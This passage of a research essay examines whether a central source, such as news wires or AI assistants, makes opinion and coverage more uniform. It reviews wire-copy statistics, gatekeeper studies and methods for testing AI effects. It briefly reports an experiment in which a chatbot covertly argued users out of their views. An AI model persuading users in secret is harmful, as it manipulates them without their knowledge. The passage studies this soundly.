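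Grouping errors have the opposite effect. A language model that checked the groups judged that about 14% of the similar claims left outside a group belonged inside it, and each such miss makes a source look more diverse than it is. The method also counts false claims the same as true ones, so a model could raise its score by making things up. Finally, 200 requests show what a model offers to a whole population, but a single user, who may read one answer, sees far less of it.

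### Opinion

The usual measure of the spread of opinion is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. The table shows how four imaginary populations answer a question about new levees on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong support.

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | Effective number of answers (entropy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
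| Half at 2, half at 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Half at 3, half at 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One eighth at 1, three quarters at 3, one eighth at 5 | 3 | 1 | +1 | 2.1 |

Every answer in the second row is one point higher than in the first, but the standard deviation is still 1, so large-scale persuasion does not necessarily narrow opinion.

Persuasion can narrow the spread of opinion without moving the average. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued against each person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. If equal numbers of supporters at 4 and opponents at 2 each moved half a point towards the other side, the average would stay at 3 and the standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.5. If the chatbot instead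 argued for the policy with everyone, the same half-point movement would raise the average and leave the spread unchanged. An effect size reported "in the direction of persuasion" would be identical in the two cases, so it can't by itself show whether people have become more alike.

Entropy treats answers as unordered labels. That suits a question such as which problem facing the country is most important, but when the answers lie on a scale, entropy ignores the distance between them. The first and third rows of the table have the same entropy, although the answers in the third row are twice as far apart.

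DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, distinguish four ways a public can be divided. One is the spread of opinion, and another is bimodality, the degree to which people cluster in two camps with few in between. They measure bimodality by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3. Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, positive for a sharp peak and close to −2 for two equal camps. The first and last rows of the table have the same standard deviation, but only the first describes a public split into two camps.

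Researchers also measure how closely people's answers to different questions go together. If everyone held extreme views but picked each one by tossing a coin, opinion on every question would be as divided as possible, yet no lasting camps would form, because people who disagreed on one question would often agree on another. People could learn from a shared source which opinions belong together, and this could create camps without changing the spread of opinion on any one question.

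The last of the four is the distance between groups, such as regions or age groups. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of opinion in a whole country equals the average variance within its towns plus the variance between the towns' averages. If towns become more alike while opinions within each town become more varied, the national variance may not change. Testing whether a central supplier erases local differences therefore requires comparing the towns as well as measuring the total.

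Survey scales can also mislead. If people at 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale all become more favourable, the person at 5 cannot move higher, so the answers may become 4, 5 and 5. This apparent loss of variety comes from the length of the scale. People who answer "don't know" cause another problem. DiMaggio and colleagues left them out and checked whether their number had changed over time. That check would be essential in studies of assistants, because if people without an opinion form a moderate one after consulting a chatbot, the measured spread falls even though nobody has changed their mind.

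### What a causal test of assistants needs

The cleanest way to test the effect of assistants is to assign access at random, because people who use them are younger than people who don't and differ in many other ways. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. They surveyed participants every week and compared everyone assigned to the persuasive version with everyone assigned to an ordinary one, whether or not the topic ever came up.

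After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen it mention a basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to every version, and the share rose to 60%. Eight weeks with the persuasive version moved opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on experiments where everyone must discuss the topic.

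Researchers who can't control access to an assistant can encourage its use, for instance by giving a random half of the participants a free subscription. Suppose the offer raises regular use from 40% to 60% and shifts the average opinion by 0.02 standard deviations. If the offer affects opinion only through use, the average shift among people who took up the assistant because of the offer is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1 standard deviations. This division works for averages but not for standard deviations, so a study of narrowing needs either a more elaborate calculation or a design in which nearly everyone complies.

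The comparison group matters as much as the randomization. Almost any decent source will bring uninformed guesses closer together, so comparing an assistant's users with people who receive no information shows only that information reduces ignorance. To isolate the effect of sharing one source, some participants should all use the same assistant while others use a search engine, their usual newspapers or a mixture of assistants. The experiment on basic income compared versions of one chatbot, so it could test the effect of instructing the chatbot to persuade but not the effect of having an assistant. A 28-day trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) likewise assigned 981 people to different configurations of ChatGPT.

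Outages offer a natural experiment, since users don't choose when a service fails. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages, including 709 disruptions of language-model providers that lasted between one hour and a day. Wu used it to study people who write automated cryptocurrency-trading programs, comparing days with more and fewer hours of disruption. The analysis adjusts for the day of the week and the month, tracks the effect for three more days, and includes activities that an outage should not affect. New trading programs fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour disruption, while programs already running continued as usual.

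The same design could show whether the wording of news stories or online posts becomes more varied when a popular assistant is down. I doubt it would work for beliefs. Few people revise an opinion because a chatbot was unavailable for an afternoon, and many will open a rival one.

Italy blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare programmers there with programmers in France and Portugal, based on the activity of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Suppose the spread of opinion rose from 1.00 to 1.04 in Italy during the ban and from 1.00 to 1.01 in France. The estimated effect of the ban would be 0.04 minus 0.01, or 0.03, assuming Italy would otherwise have changed as much as France did. The method is weaker when people evade the ban. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital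 Technology* (2023), Italians soon found ways around the block, and the drop in their output was short-lived.

Model updates may be more useful for studying belief. When a company replaces its model, millions of users can start getting a different answer to the same question on the same day. If the new model gives a different estimate of the cost of a levee but the same account of a vaccine, users' opinions should change on levees but not on vaccines, and the opinions of people who use rival assistants should not change on either. Researchers can use this design only if they recorded the old model's answers before it was withdrawn and were already surveying its users.

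Any of these tests should follow people for months. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a shift in attitudes towards social media had shrunk by 40% after three weeks. Other effects may build up slowly, especially if models learn from text that their users wrote. Randomizing individuals can miss those effects, because people in the comparison group also read what assistant users write. Randomizing whole towns or schools would capture more of them but would leave far fewer units to compare.

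### How many people a test needs

Changes in spread are hard to detect. If answers follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of the standard deviation in a sample of n people has a standard error of about 1/√(2n), so the difference between two groups of n has a standard error of about 1/√n. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. Each group therefore needs about (2.8/ln(1 − f))² people, where f is the proportional fall in the standard deviation.

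Detecting a 5% fall in the spread of opinion takes about 3,000 people per group, and detecting a 10% fall takes about 700. In the levee model, spread falls by 5% if everyone gives the assistant 5% of the weight. About 120 people per group are enough to detect a shift in the average of 0.36 standard deviations, which was the effect of the single persuasive conversation in the basic-income experiment. Trials designed to detect persuasion are therefore often too small to detect narrowing. With the 2,566 people who completed its final survey, the basic-income experiment could reliably have detected a fall in spread of about 7 or 8%, but not a much smaller one.

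Real studies need more people than the formula suggests. If only 60% of the treated group encounters the topic, a 10% fall among those people becomes a fall of about 6% in the whole group, and the requirement rises from 700 to about 2,100. Careless or random answers also dilute the effect. If they account for half the variance, a 10% fall in the spread of real opinions appears as a 5% fall in the survey. Distributions with more extreme answers than a bell curve need larger samples too, about 50% larger when the excess kurtosis is 1. A difference-in-differences study that surveys new people each time compares four standard deviations instead of two, so detecting a 5% change takes about 6,000 people per sample.

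Another difficulty is that when many participants use the same model, adding more of them does not average out the influence they share, as the levee model also showed. Let r be the correlation between the changes in opinion of any two users of one model. For estimating the average effect of assistants in general, m users then count as only m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent people. If r is 0.01, 1,000 users count as 91 and 10,000 count as 99, and no number of users counts as more than 100.

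The same reasoning applies to events. The Italian ban affected thousands of programmers but happened only once, and anything else that changed in Italy that month would affect all of them. For a similar reason, Wu's calculations allow for errors within the same week to be related.

A large trial can still measure what one model does to opinion on one question. To learn about assistants in general, researchers would do better to spread participants across several models and many questions than to recruit more users of one model. But three companies receive most of the traffic, so the effects of their models may matter most in practice.

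## How much of the news was copied from the wires

Counts of copied stories show how widely a few suppliers' text spread, but not how readers interpreted it. The counts depend on how researchers define a copy, and they are much higher for news websites than for printed newspapers.

### American newspapers, 1878 to 1977

No complete archive exists of what the wires sent, so Silcock and colleagues reconstructed one from the newspapers that printed it. Their *Newswire* dataset draws on 138 million front-page articles and contains 2.7 million distinct wire articles, which the papers printed about 32 million times. Each wire article appeared about 12 times on average, and these printings made up about 23% of the front-page articles.

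The average of 12 has errors in both directions. The dataset leaves out articles that appeared three times or fewer, which raises the average. Suppose a wire sends ten dispatches in a day. One appears in 20 newspapers, four appear in five newspapers each, and five appear in only one each. The true average is 4.5 printings, but the dataset would keep only the five most widely printed dispatches, which average 8. Lost newspapers lower the average because their printings aren't counted.

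The 23% figure is probably too low. The front pages contain about 9 million repeat copies that the dataset doesn't count as wire copy. If these all came in pairs and were all wire articles, the share would be about 36%, but many are second scans of the same page. Dispatches that only one surviving newspaper printed are a bigger unknown, because a method that looks for reprints can't tell them from local stories. The count also gives a two-line brief the same weight as a long report from Congress, so it doesn't measure how much of the page the wires filled.

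Guarneri suggests a much higher share for the 1910s and 1920s. In a passage that Silcock and colleagues quote, Guarneri writes that most of the articles Americans read in their local papers by then "had either been bought or sold on the national news market". That market included syndicated columns and fiction, which *Newswire* filters out, and articles on the inside pages, which it doesn't cover. So the two claims are compatible, but the dataset can't confirm Guarneri's.

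McRae (2025), in *Southern Newswires*, examined every page of newspapers from 11 Southern states between 1960 and 1975. About 9.6 million of the 57.5 million articles, or 17%, were wire copy. The share rose above 18% in the mid-1960s and fell to about 12% in the early 1970s. McRae trained classifiers to recognize the copy of three services, so they could identify a dispatch even if only one newspaper printed it. But the classifiers rely on the headline, the byline and the first 100 characters, so they could miss a story if an editor had removed the credit and rewritten the opening.

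AP supplied 78% of the wire copy McRae found. These newspapers had only about 1.5 effective suppliers, compared with about 2.5 for assistants' web visits on the same measure.

McRae keeps each newspaper's version of a dispatch, because local editors often shortened or reworded the text and left the agency's name on it. Silcock and colleagues report that the wires' regional bureaus sometimes cut a story before it reached those editors. Readers in two towns could therefore read noticeably different articles that both carried AP's name. McRae built the collection so that researchers could study these edits, but does not report how often they changed a story's meaning.

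### News websites

Researchers who study recent news can compare it directly with an agency's output. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) compared all 119,452 items that ANP, the main Dutch news agency, released in 2014 with 247,161 articles from three national newspapers, their websites and Nu.nl, a popular online-only news site. An article counted as agency copy if its words closely matched an ANP item from the same day or the two days before.

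By this test, 48% of the articles were agency copy. The average was 23% in print and 68% online. Nu.nl had the highest share, 75%, although it edited the copy more than the newspapers' websites did, which typically shortened an ANP story and changed one or two words. In print, the share ranged from 12% at De Telegraaf, a popular daily, to 48% at the free newspaper Metro. Boumans and colleagues left out opinion, lifestyle and regional news, so agency copy probably made up a smaller share of everything these outlets published.

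Readers can't always tell when they are reading agency copy. Most of the Dutch outlets usually credited ANP, but De Telegraaf never did.

*A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2016) examined political news in five Dutch national newspapers and measured the influence of the news agency ANP in two ways. About 31% of print articles covered an event that ANP had already reported, but only about 9% were near copies of ANP's text. Both shares rose between 1996 and 2008 and then levelled off or fell, so print newspapers relied on ANP only slightly more in 2013 than in 1996. Circulation and newsroom jobs fell sharply over the same period, so cuts at newspapers do not automatically lead to more copying. ANP had also cut staff, and it published fewer political stories in 2013 than in 2008.

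Near copies of ANP stories made up 50% to 75% of the political news on the websites of the four newspapers that subscribed to ANP. Half of these copies appeared within 12 minutes of ANP's version. The websites also tended to choose the same items. At three of them, more than 90% of the stories traced to ANP came from items that the other sites had also used. One company owned all three and ran their general news from a central desk, which explains some of the overlap. The print papers mostly chose different ANP stories, and the overlap between any two was usually below 30%.

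A newspaper that prints few of an agency's items has more room to differ from its rivals. Boumans and colleagues report that print newspapers used 17% of ANP's items and websites used 58%. They also report that all outlets together used only 41%, which is less than the websites alone, so the exact figures are doubtful.

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) tracked what 86 news outlets in France published online in 2013. It grouped articles by event and looked for passages identical to ones in earlier articles about the same event. Only 33% of the text was original. Text copied from other news outlets made up 16% of the total, or 61% with news agencies included, so most of the copied text came from agencies.

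The 33% applies only to events with more than ten articles, which accounted for a third of everything published. Most of the remaining articles came from local newspapers, often about local affairs that nobody else reported, so French online news as a whole was more original than the 33% figure. But the method detects only exact copying, so it misses rewritten stories.

A quarter of the stories appeared at a second outlet within four minutes, and half within 22 minutes. Some outlets posted agency copy automatically. Four minutes is too short to check a story, so a mistake by the agency could reach many readers before anyone noticed.

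Šķestere (2025), in *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat*, found that 47% of articles on Latvian news sites drew on the national agency, LETA, and that 37% were near copies. The study covers 1,318 articles about a single reform, the merger of the country's municipalities, and uses a looser test for agency copy than the Dutch study of 2014. The public broadcaster's site relied on LETA least, while at some commercial sites about three quarters of the articles drew on it. LETA's editor-in-chief told Šķestere that the agency publishes different views in separate stories and leaves it to the outlets to combine them into a full account, which an outlet does not do when it reposts a single story almost unchanged.

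News agencies also reuse material from other organizations. About a quarter of LETA's items on the reform closely resembled press releases. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slovenia's national agency, which has few correspondents abroad, reuses foreign agencies' reports. The abstract gives the share of the agency's English-language articles containing reused material as 52%, but the counts in the paper come to 37%. The agency mostly paraphrased and combined its sources. Two national agencies can therefore share some sources even if neither copies the other.

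### Newer counts and AI rewriting

*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025) studied 104,761 Danish online articles from 2022 and found that about 51% closely matched copy from Ritzau, the national news agency. This is close to the Latvian figure and well below the Dutch one for websites.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true figure is higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection. If a story had exactly one copy elsewhere, there was about a 28% chance that the copy was also in the sample.

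The researchers also sorted 150 matched pairs by the reason for the match. Wire copy accounted for 52 pairs, sharing between newspapers with the same owner for 40, and other syndication for 22. Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. Counting all copied text is therefore much less informative about wire services than comparing articles with an agency's own output.

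Copying will be harder to count as newsrooms start to use AI for rewriting. The detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of reprints edited as a newspaper might edit them. When they had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles, it caught none of the rewrites.

Rewriting can make coverage look more varied while removing information. Johansen and Baumann compared how Danish journalists and a language model adapted the same Ritzau stories. The journalists left out 12% of the names of people, places and organizations, and the model left out 25%. In simulations, replacing some of the Danish articles with AI rewrites of other articles usually made coverage of the same topic less similar. Measured copying could therefore fall in the future simply because outlets are paraphrasing the same reports.

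### Newspapers that dropped an agency

One way to test an agency's influence is to see how newspapers change when they stop using it. In March 2024, Gannett and McClatchy, which together published more than 230 American news outlets, said they would stop using AP's journalism (Bauder, 2024, *Gannett, McClatchy news chains say they will stop using Associated Press content*). A McClatchy executive said AP's content served "less than 1% of our readers" (Straight Arrow News, *Media pays AP for news content, but Gannett, McClatchy cut ties*). No published study appears to have measured how the newspapers changed.

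Such a study would be difficult. Barrett Media, a trade publication, reported that both chains planned to fill the gap with stories from sister papers, which would replace one shared source with another. It also said they had already reduced their use of AP, so a comparison that began in March 2024 could miss much of the effect. Later changes in coverage would be hard to separate from the effects of staff cuts, such as McClatchy's layoffs of more than 90 unionized workers, which Noveck (2026) described in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*.

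The Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad ended its contract with the news agency ANP in 2010, and by 2013 its political coverage contained far fewer near copies of ANP's text. But ANP had still reported many of the same events first. Dropping the agency seems to have changed the paper's wording more than its topics. ANP's earlier reports don't prove that NRC was still following it, because an agency that publishes all day will often be ahead of an afternoon newspaper. NRC's journalists could still read ANP's news free on other websites, though.

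### Sameness between newspapers and range within one

The share of copied stories can't show whether the wire added to a newspaper or replaced its own reporting. Suppose newspapers in two towns each print ten local stories. If both add the same ten wire stories, half the stories in each paper are copied. The share is also half if both replace five local stories with the same five wire stories.

| | Stories in each paper | Share that both papers carry | Different stories across both papers |
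| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wire service | 10 | 0% | 20 |
| Wire adds ten stories | 20 | 50% | 30 |
| Wire replaces five local stories | 10 | 50% | 15 |

The two papers become equally alike whether wire stories are added to local ones or replace them. But if they are added, every reader has twice as much to choose from, and if they replace local stories, each town loses half its local news.

Much wire copy was news that a small newspaper could not have gathered for itself. In *Newswire*, 27% of the articles came from Washington and about a quarter from abroad. The Danish study also suggests that agencies widen the range of news. When Johansen and Baumann removed the articles that matched Ritzau's copy, the number of topics with at least two articles fell from 9,267 to 5,338. Coverage of the remaining topics became only slightly more varied. This comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat,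 because it leaves out anything that outlets would have published in place of the agency's stories.

There is also evidence that wire copy replaces reporting. The editor-in-chief of the Latvian public broadcaster's site told Šķestere that "we will not do something just because we can use news articles" from LETA. In 2024 a journalist told the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, that wire services had increasingly filled the gaps as the reporting staff shrank. Readers of such a newsroom may still get national news, but the wire may also make it easier to go without a local reporter. The newsroom would also have little to replace the wire with if the agency failed. Boumans and colleagues think large Dutch news companies could replace ANP's service themselves but small ones could not.

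Counts of published text can also exaggerate how much copied text people read. Original text made up a third of what French outlets published about the events that Cagé and colleagues tracked, but they estimate that it received between 45% and 61% of the views. The estimate is rough because they had to infer most of these views from shares on social media.

Copying can still mislead people about how well supported a claim is. If a wire service gets a death toll wrong and 20 newspapers reprint it, a reader who checks three of them finds the same number in each but has consulted only one source. Metales and colleagues found a similar problem in some language models when they showed them false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note saying that all three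 were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, but none after three reports with the same note. Both models are now old, and current assistants may be better at recognizing copies.

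## Whether the wires decided what editors thought was news

A newspaper can write every story in its own words and still take its idea of what matters that day from a wire service. Around 1950, American researchers began looking for this influence by studying wire editors (also called telegraph editors), who chose which agency stories a newspaper would print.

### Watching editors choose

For a week in February 1949, a wire editor in Peoria, Illinois, saved every story he rejected from AP, United Press and International News Service, and stayed late each night to write his reasons on them. In *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, White (1964) calls him Mr. Gates and reports that he used about a tenth of the copy he received. Some of his reasons were personal. He rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and marked 16 as propaganda. All three agencies sent Mr. Gates a story about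 a cardinal's criticism of their reporting on a trial in Hungary, and he rejected it each time.

White concluded that the choice of news was highly subjective. But lack of space accounted for nearly half of the roughly 1,300 reasons Mr. Gates gave for rejecting stories, and he cited it more often late in the evening, when his pages were nearly full. A story's chances therefore depended partly on when the agency sent it.

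His tastes also affected his pages less than the supply of copy did. He told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but by White's figures he used only 7% of the human interest copy he received, the smallest share of any category, and 31% of the science copy. Human interest still filled 23% of the space he gave to wire news, and science only 5%, because the agencies sent him twenty times as much human interest copy.

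*'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (Whitney and Becker, 1982) cites a later analysis by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who ranked the categories by how much the agencies sent and by how much Mr. Gates used. The rank correlation was .64 using White's 13 categories, and it was .80 when Paul Snider repeated the study with the same editor in 1966. Merging White's categories into the seven that Whitney and Becker list raises the first figure to .93. Mr. Gates's preference for farm and science stories no longer shows once both count as national news.

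Reese and Ballinger (2001) argue in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* that White overstated the power of gatekeepers by choosing to study a wire editor, who could select only from the narrow range of news that the agencies supplied.

Gieber (1956), in *Across the Desk*, found little independence at 16 Wisconsin afternoon newspapers that subscribed only to AP. They printed 51% of the items AP sent, with individual papers ranging from 37% to 69%, and the mix of categories they printed roughly matched the mix AP sent. The editors said they had no time to weigh what a story contained, and most shortened stories by cutting paragraphs from the bottom. When Gieber asked which kinds of news they would emphasize, the overwhelming majority answered "none".

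Gieber called AP the real selector of the news. But the editors he studied depended on AP mostly because they had deadlines to meet and columns to fill. What they printed often didn't match the news values they described. An editor can print whatever arrives without believing it is the day's most important news.

David Gold and Jerry Simmons found a similar pattern at 24 Iowa dailies that took all their state, national and international news from a single AP wire. They ranked 13 categories of news by how much AP sent and by how much each paper printed. Whitney and Becker report that the rankings had a coefficient of concordance of .915. This measure is 0 when rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when they are all identical. A value of .915 here corresponds to an average rank correlation of about .91 between pairs of rankings.

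### Why a match is not proof of influence

Gold and Simmons saw two possible explanations. Local editors might accept the wire's emphasis more or less uncritically, or they might agree with the wire's editors about what is news. The second is plausible because the two groups belonged to one profession. Breed (1955), in *Newspaper 'Opinion Leaders' and Processes of Standardization*, interviewed about 120 newspaper journalists and found that most of those who left a paper went to a larger one or to a wire service.

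A match can also arise without influence or agreement. If AP sends 20 stories about politics and five about labour, an editor who picks a fifth of them at random will on average print four about politics and one about labour. The editor's ranking of topics then matches AP's, although the editor hasn't judged any of the stories.

To tell these explanations apart, someone has to change the wire's proportions and see what editors do.

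### The Ohio experiment

Whitney and Becker did this in May 1979 with 46 of the 52 people who selected wire news at the main newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. On average they had been wire editors for 7.5 years. Each editor went through two files of 98 cards, each card carrying the opening paragraph of a story, and chose 21 stories from each file. AP's Ohio newspaper wire sent about 98 such items for a typical morning or evening paper, and the largest newspaper in the two cities printed about 21 a day.

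One file contained 14 stories in each of seven categories. The other had roughly the proportions that Mr. Gates had received in 1966, ranging from five labour stories to 24 international ones. Five journalism teachers and staff rated every story's newsworthiness, and the researchers used the ratings to make each category about equally newsworthy in the two files. About half the editors started with each file, and the order made no detectable difference.

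Whitney and Becker reasoned that if editors also chose equal numbers from the equal file, this would be strong evidence that the wires set their priorities. If editors went back to the usual proportions, they and the wires would seem to share news values. If editors did neither, they might follow the wire's proportions when these look normal and otherwise ignore them.

| Category | Share of equal file | Share of picks | Share of usual file | Share of picks |
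| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

With the usual file, the editors' picks followed the supply, with a correlation of .71. With the equal file, their picks were not evenly divided, but they did not return to the usual mix either. Their correlation with the usual proportions was −.41, which is not significantly different from zero. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms accept the routine mix uncritically and that shared news values explain little.

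International news was the exception. It made up 24.5% of the usual file but only 13.4% of the picks, and the correlation for the other six categories alone would be .97. It was also the least popular category in the equal file. The editors evidently had a settled preference against international news, and they acted on that preference even when the wire sent more international news than anything else. But they still chose more of it when the file contained more.

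The experiment is good evidence that supply affects the mix of stories editors choose, because the same editors chose differently when the supply changed. Six categories made up different shares of the two files, and in five of them the share of editors' picks moved in the same direction. When political stories rose from 14% to 21% of the file, they rose from 10% to 22% of the picks.

It is much weaker evidence that editors took the proportions as guidance. Suppose editors prefer some categories to others and ignore how many stories each contains. Their picks from the equal file, where every category had the same number of stories, then reveal their preferences. Multiplying those preferences by the supply in the usual file predicts picks that correlate with the real ones at .73, slightly better than supply alone. The predicted share for politics, 16%, is too low, so the proportions may have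 guided editors a little, but the particular stories on the cards could also explain the gap.

The equal file also does not rule out that local and wire editors share the same values. A wire may send a lot of political news because politics produces a lot of events, rather than because its editors value each political story highly. A local editor who agreed with the wire's editors about every story would still pick fewer political stories from a file that held fewer of them.

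An editor who prints more politics because more of it arrives will stop when less arrives, but one who has come to believe that politics is more important will go looking for it. This difference matters for whether a central supplier narrows what people think. The Ohio results show the first kind of influence but do not settle whether the wires had the second.

The statistics are also fragile because the correlations are calculated from only seven categories, and recruiting more editors would not have added any. The correlation of .71 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The correlation of −.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.9 to .5, so a close return to the usual mix is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

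The task was also artificial. The editors had no page to fill and no rival to watch, and the researchers had left out the biggest current stories. The editors received all the cards at once, which removed the effect of timing seen in Mr. Gates's notes. Since Gieber's editors blamed lack of time for their dependence on AP, a task without a deadline may understate how closely editors followed the wire at work. The results come from two cities in one state in 1979, and the "usual" proportions came from one editor's wire 13 years earlier.

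### The same mix from different stories

Editors can match a wire's proportions and still print different news. If two editors each picked 21 of the 98 stories at random, they would have only four or five in common on average. The Ohio editors agreed more than that. In the equal file, seven stories were each chosen by at least half of the editors, which would almost never happen by chance, so they shared some judgement about individual stories. But seven is only a third of the 21 stories each editor had to choose. In the usual file, at least half of the editors chose each of 24 stories, so they agreed more about individual stories when the mix was familiar.

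Studies of printed newspapers also found a good deal of variety. In 1959 Guido Stempel compared the wire stories in six small Michigan dailies, and Whitney and Becker report that only eight of 764 appeared in all six. That is a demanding test, because even if each paper had printed a random half of the stories, only about 12 would have appeared in all six. Stempel's figure for overall agreement between the papers, 31%, is more informative, and it is also low enough to leave most of the choice to the individual paper.

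In 1964 Stempel examined how 21 big-city papers used AP's main afternoon wire. On average they printed 22% of its items, ranging from 11% at a New York paper to 34% at one in Rochester. They used 22% of the stories from Washington, 20% of those from the rest of the country and 24% of those from abroad. Taken together, the papers kept almost exactly AP's balance between home and foreign news while leaving out more than three quarters of its stories. Three such broad categories can hide large differences in topic, but the result fits the evidence from Iowa and Ohio that the wires standardized the mix of topics more than the choice of stories.

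The main exception was probably the top of the front page. At the start of each news day, the agencies sent out a "budget", a list of the ten or so stories they expected to be most important. AP's general news editor and two assistants, working in shifts, decided what went on AP's national list. Every editor Breed asked looked at the budget daily. The managing editor of an Ohio paper with a circulation of 90,000 said, "You can almost make up your paper without seeing the news". *The Gate-Keeper* (Dimmick, 1974) cites a 1966 survey by B. H. Liebes in which a quarter of telegraph editors admitted that the budget decided their choices.

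The budget is better evidence of influence on editors' judgement than the proportions are, because AP used it to tell them which stories it considered important. The editors Gieber studied used budget stories consistently and disagreed about the rest. During a national steel strike, most of them would print a strike story only if it was on the budget. This is not conclusive, because AP presumably put the more important strike stories on the budget, and the editors might have chosen those anyway.

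Breed found that small papers also copied the news judgement of larger ones, especially the New York Times, which made front pages more alike. United Press contributed by telling its subscribers what the big papers were featuring. To measure the effect, Breed proposed checking whether nearby papers followed a leading paper's front-page changes while distant ones did not, but he did not carry out the test.

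But competition sometimes led editors to differ from other news outlets. Dimmick describes an editor of an afternoon suburban paper who assumed that commuters had already heard United Press International's news on the radio, and so preferred AP's version of major stories. In Trenton, New Jersey, one newspaper ran news of $700,000 in federal aid for slum clearance on its front page in several issues. Its larger rival gave the news a few lines at the bottom of its weekly council report because it did not want to follow a smaller paper's story.

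## Whether the wires spread the norm of impartial reporting

Rival newspapers can choose different stories and still agree that a news report should state the facts and leave out the reporter's opinion. American newspapers did not always agree on this. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2004), Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin report that 89% of daily newspapers in the larger cities openly supported a political party in 1870, but only 38% did by 1920.

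A popular explanation credits the wire services. AP supplied the same report to Republican and Democratic papers, and a dispatch calling the Democratic candidate a scoundrel would have been useless to many of them. AP therefore had to leave opinion out, and local reporters, who saw its copy every day, picked up the habit. (Companies whose AI assistants serve users of every party have a similar reason to sound neutral.)

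This explanation combines two claims that need different evidence. Wire copy may have replaced partisan stories, which would change what papers printed without changing anyone's idea of how to write a story. Or the papers' own journalists may have begun to write the way wire reporters did.

### Campaign news in Wisconsin

*News Bias and the Telegraph* (Shaw, 1967) examined both possibilities in Wisconsin's English-language dailies. Shaw read 441 issues from the Octobers of presidential election years between 1852 and 1916, and found 1,097 news stories about the campaigns. Shaw counted a story as biased if its wording would give a present-day reader a good or bad impression of a candidate. These judgements correlated at .96 with those of two people who checked them.

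Wire services supplied none of the campaign stories in the 1852 and 1856 samples, 47.4% in 1880 and 88.5% in 1884. The share of biased stories fell from 42.1% in 1880 to 3.3% in 1884. The jump in wire copy followed a rapid expansion of the telegraph. Western Union nearly doubled its length of wire between 1880 and 1884, and press messages on its ordinary lines rose from about 2.5 million in 1880 to 24.7 million in 1887.

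The table compares all the elections up to 1880 with all the later ones.

| Source of story | Stories, 1852–1880 | Biased | Stories, 1884–1916 | Biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wire | 56 | 23.2% | 653 | 1.4% |
| Other | 264 | 53.0% | 124 | 34.7% |
| All | 320 | 47.8% | 777 | 6.7% |

The share of biased stories fell in good part because papers replaced other stories with wire copy. Even if wire stories and other stories had each stayed as biased as they were before 1884, the greater use of wire copy alone would have cut it from 48% to 28%.

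Only the row for other stories bears on whether reporters imitated the wire. These stories came from the papers' own reporters, from clippings of other newspapers and occasionally from readers' letters. Their biased share fell by about a third as wire copy spread. If wire copy had only displaced partisan stories, the ones that remained should have been as partisan as before. Shaw suggested that reporters had learned to imitate the wire, but called this a conjecture that needed a separate study. The counts do not show whether reporters learned neutrality from the wire.

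The timing fits the conjecture poorly, because bias in the other stories also dropped rather sharply between 1880 and 1884, and reporters learning a style by example would probably have changed more slowly. They may also have covered different events once the wire handled the national campaign.

Shaw's coders looked for signs that a newspaper had added its own comments to a wire dispatch, such as a new opening paragraph or remarks in a different typeface. The fall from 23.2% to 1.4% for wire stories therefore means that editors mostly stopped adding opinions, not that AP's own text became more neutral. Shaw thought almost all the unaltered dispatches were neutral anyway. Editors may have stopped because they came to think the practice was wrong, or because they had too much space to fill as papers grew from four pages to ten or more.

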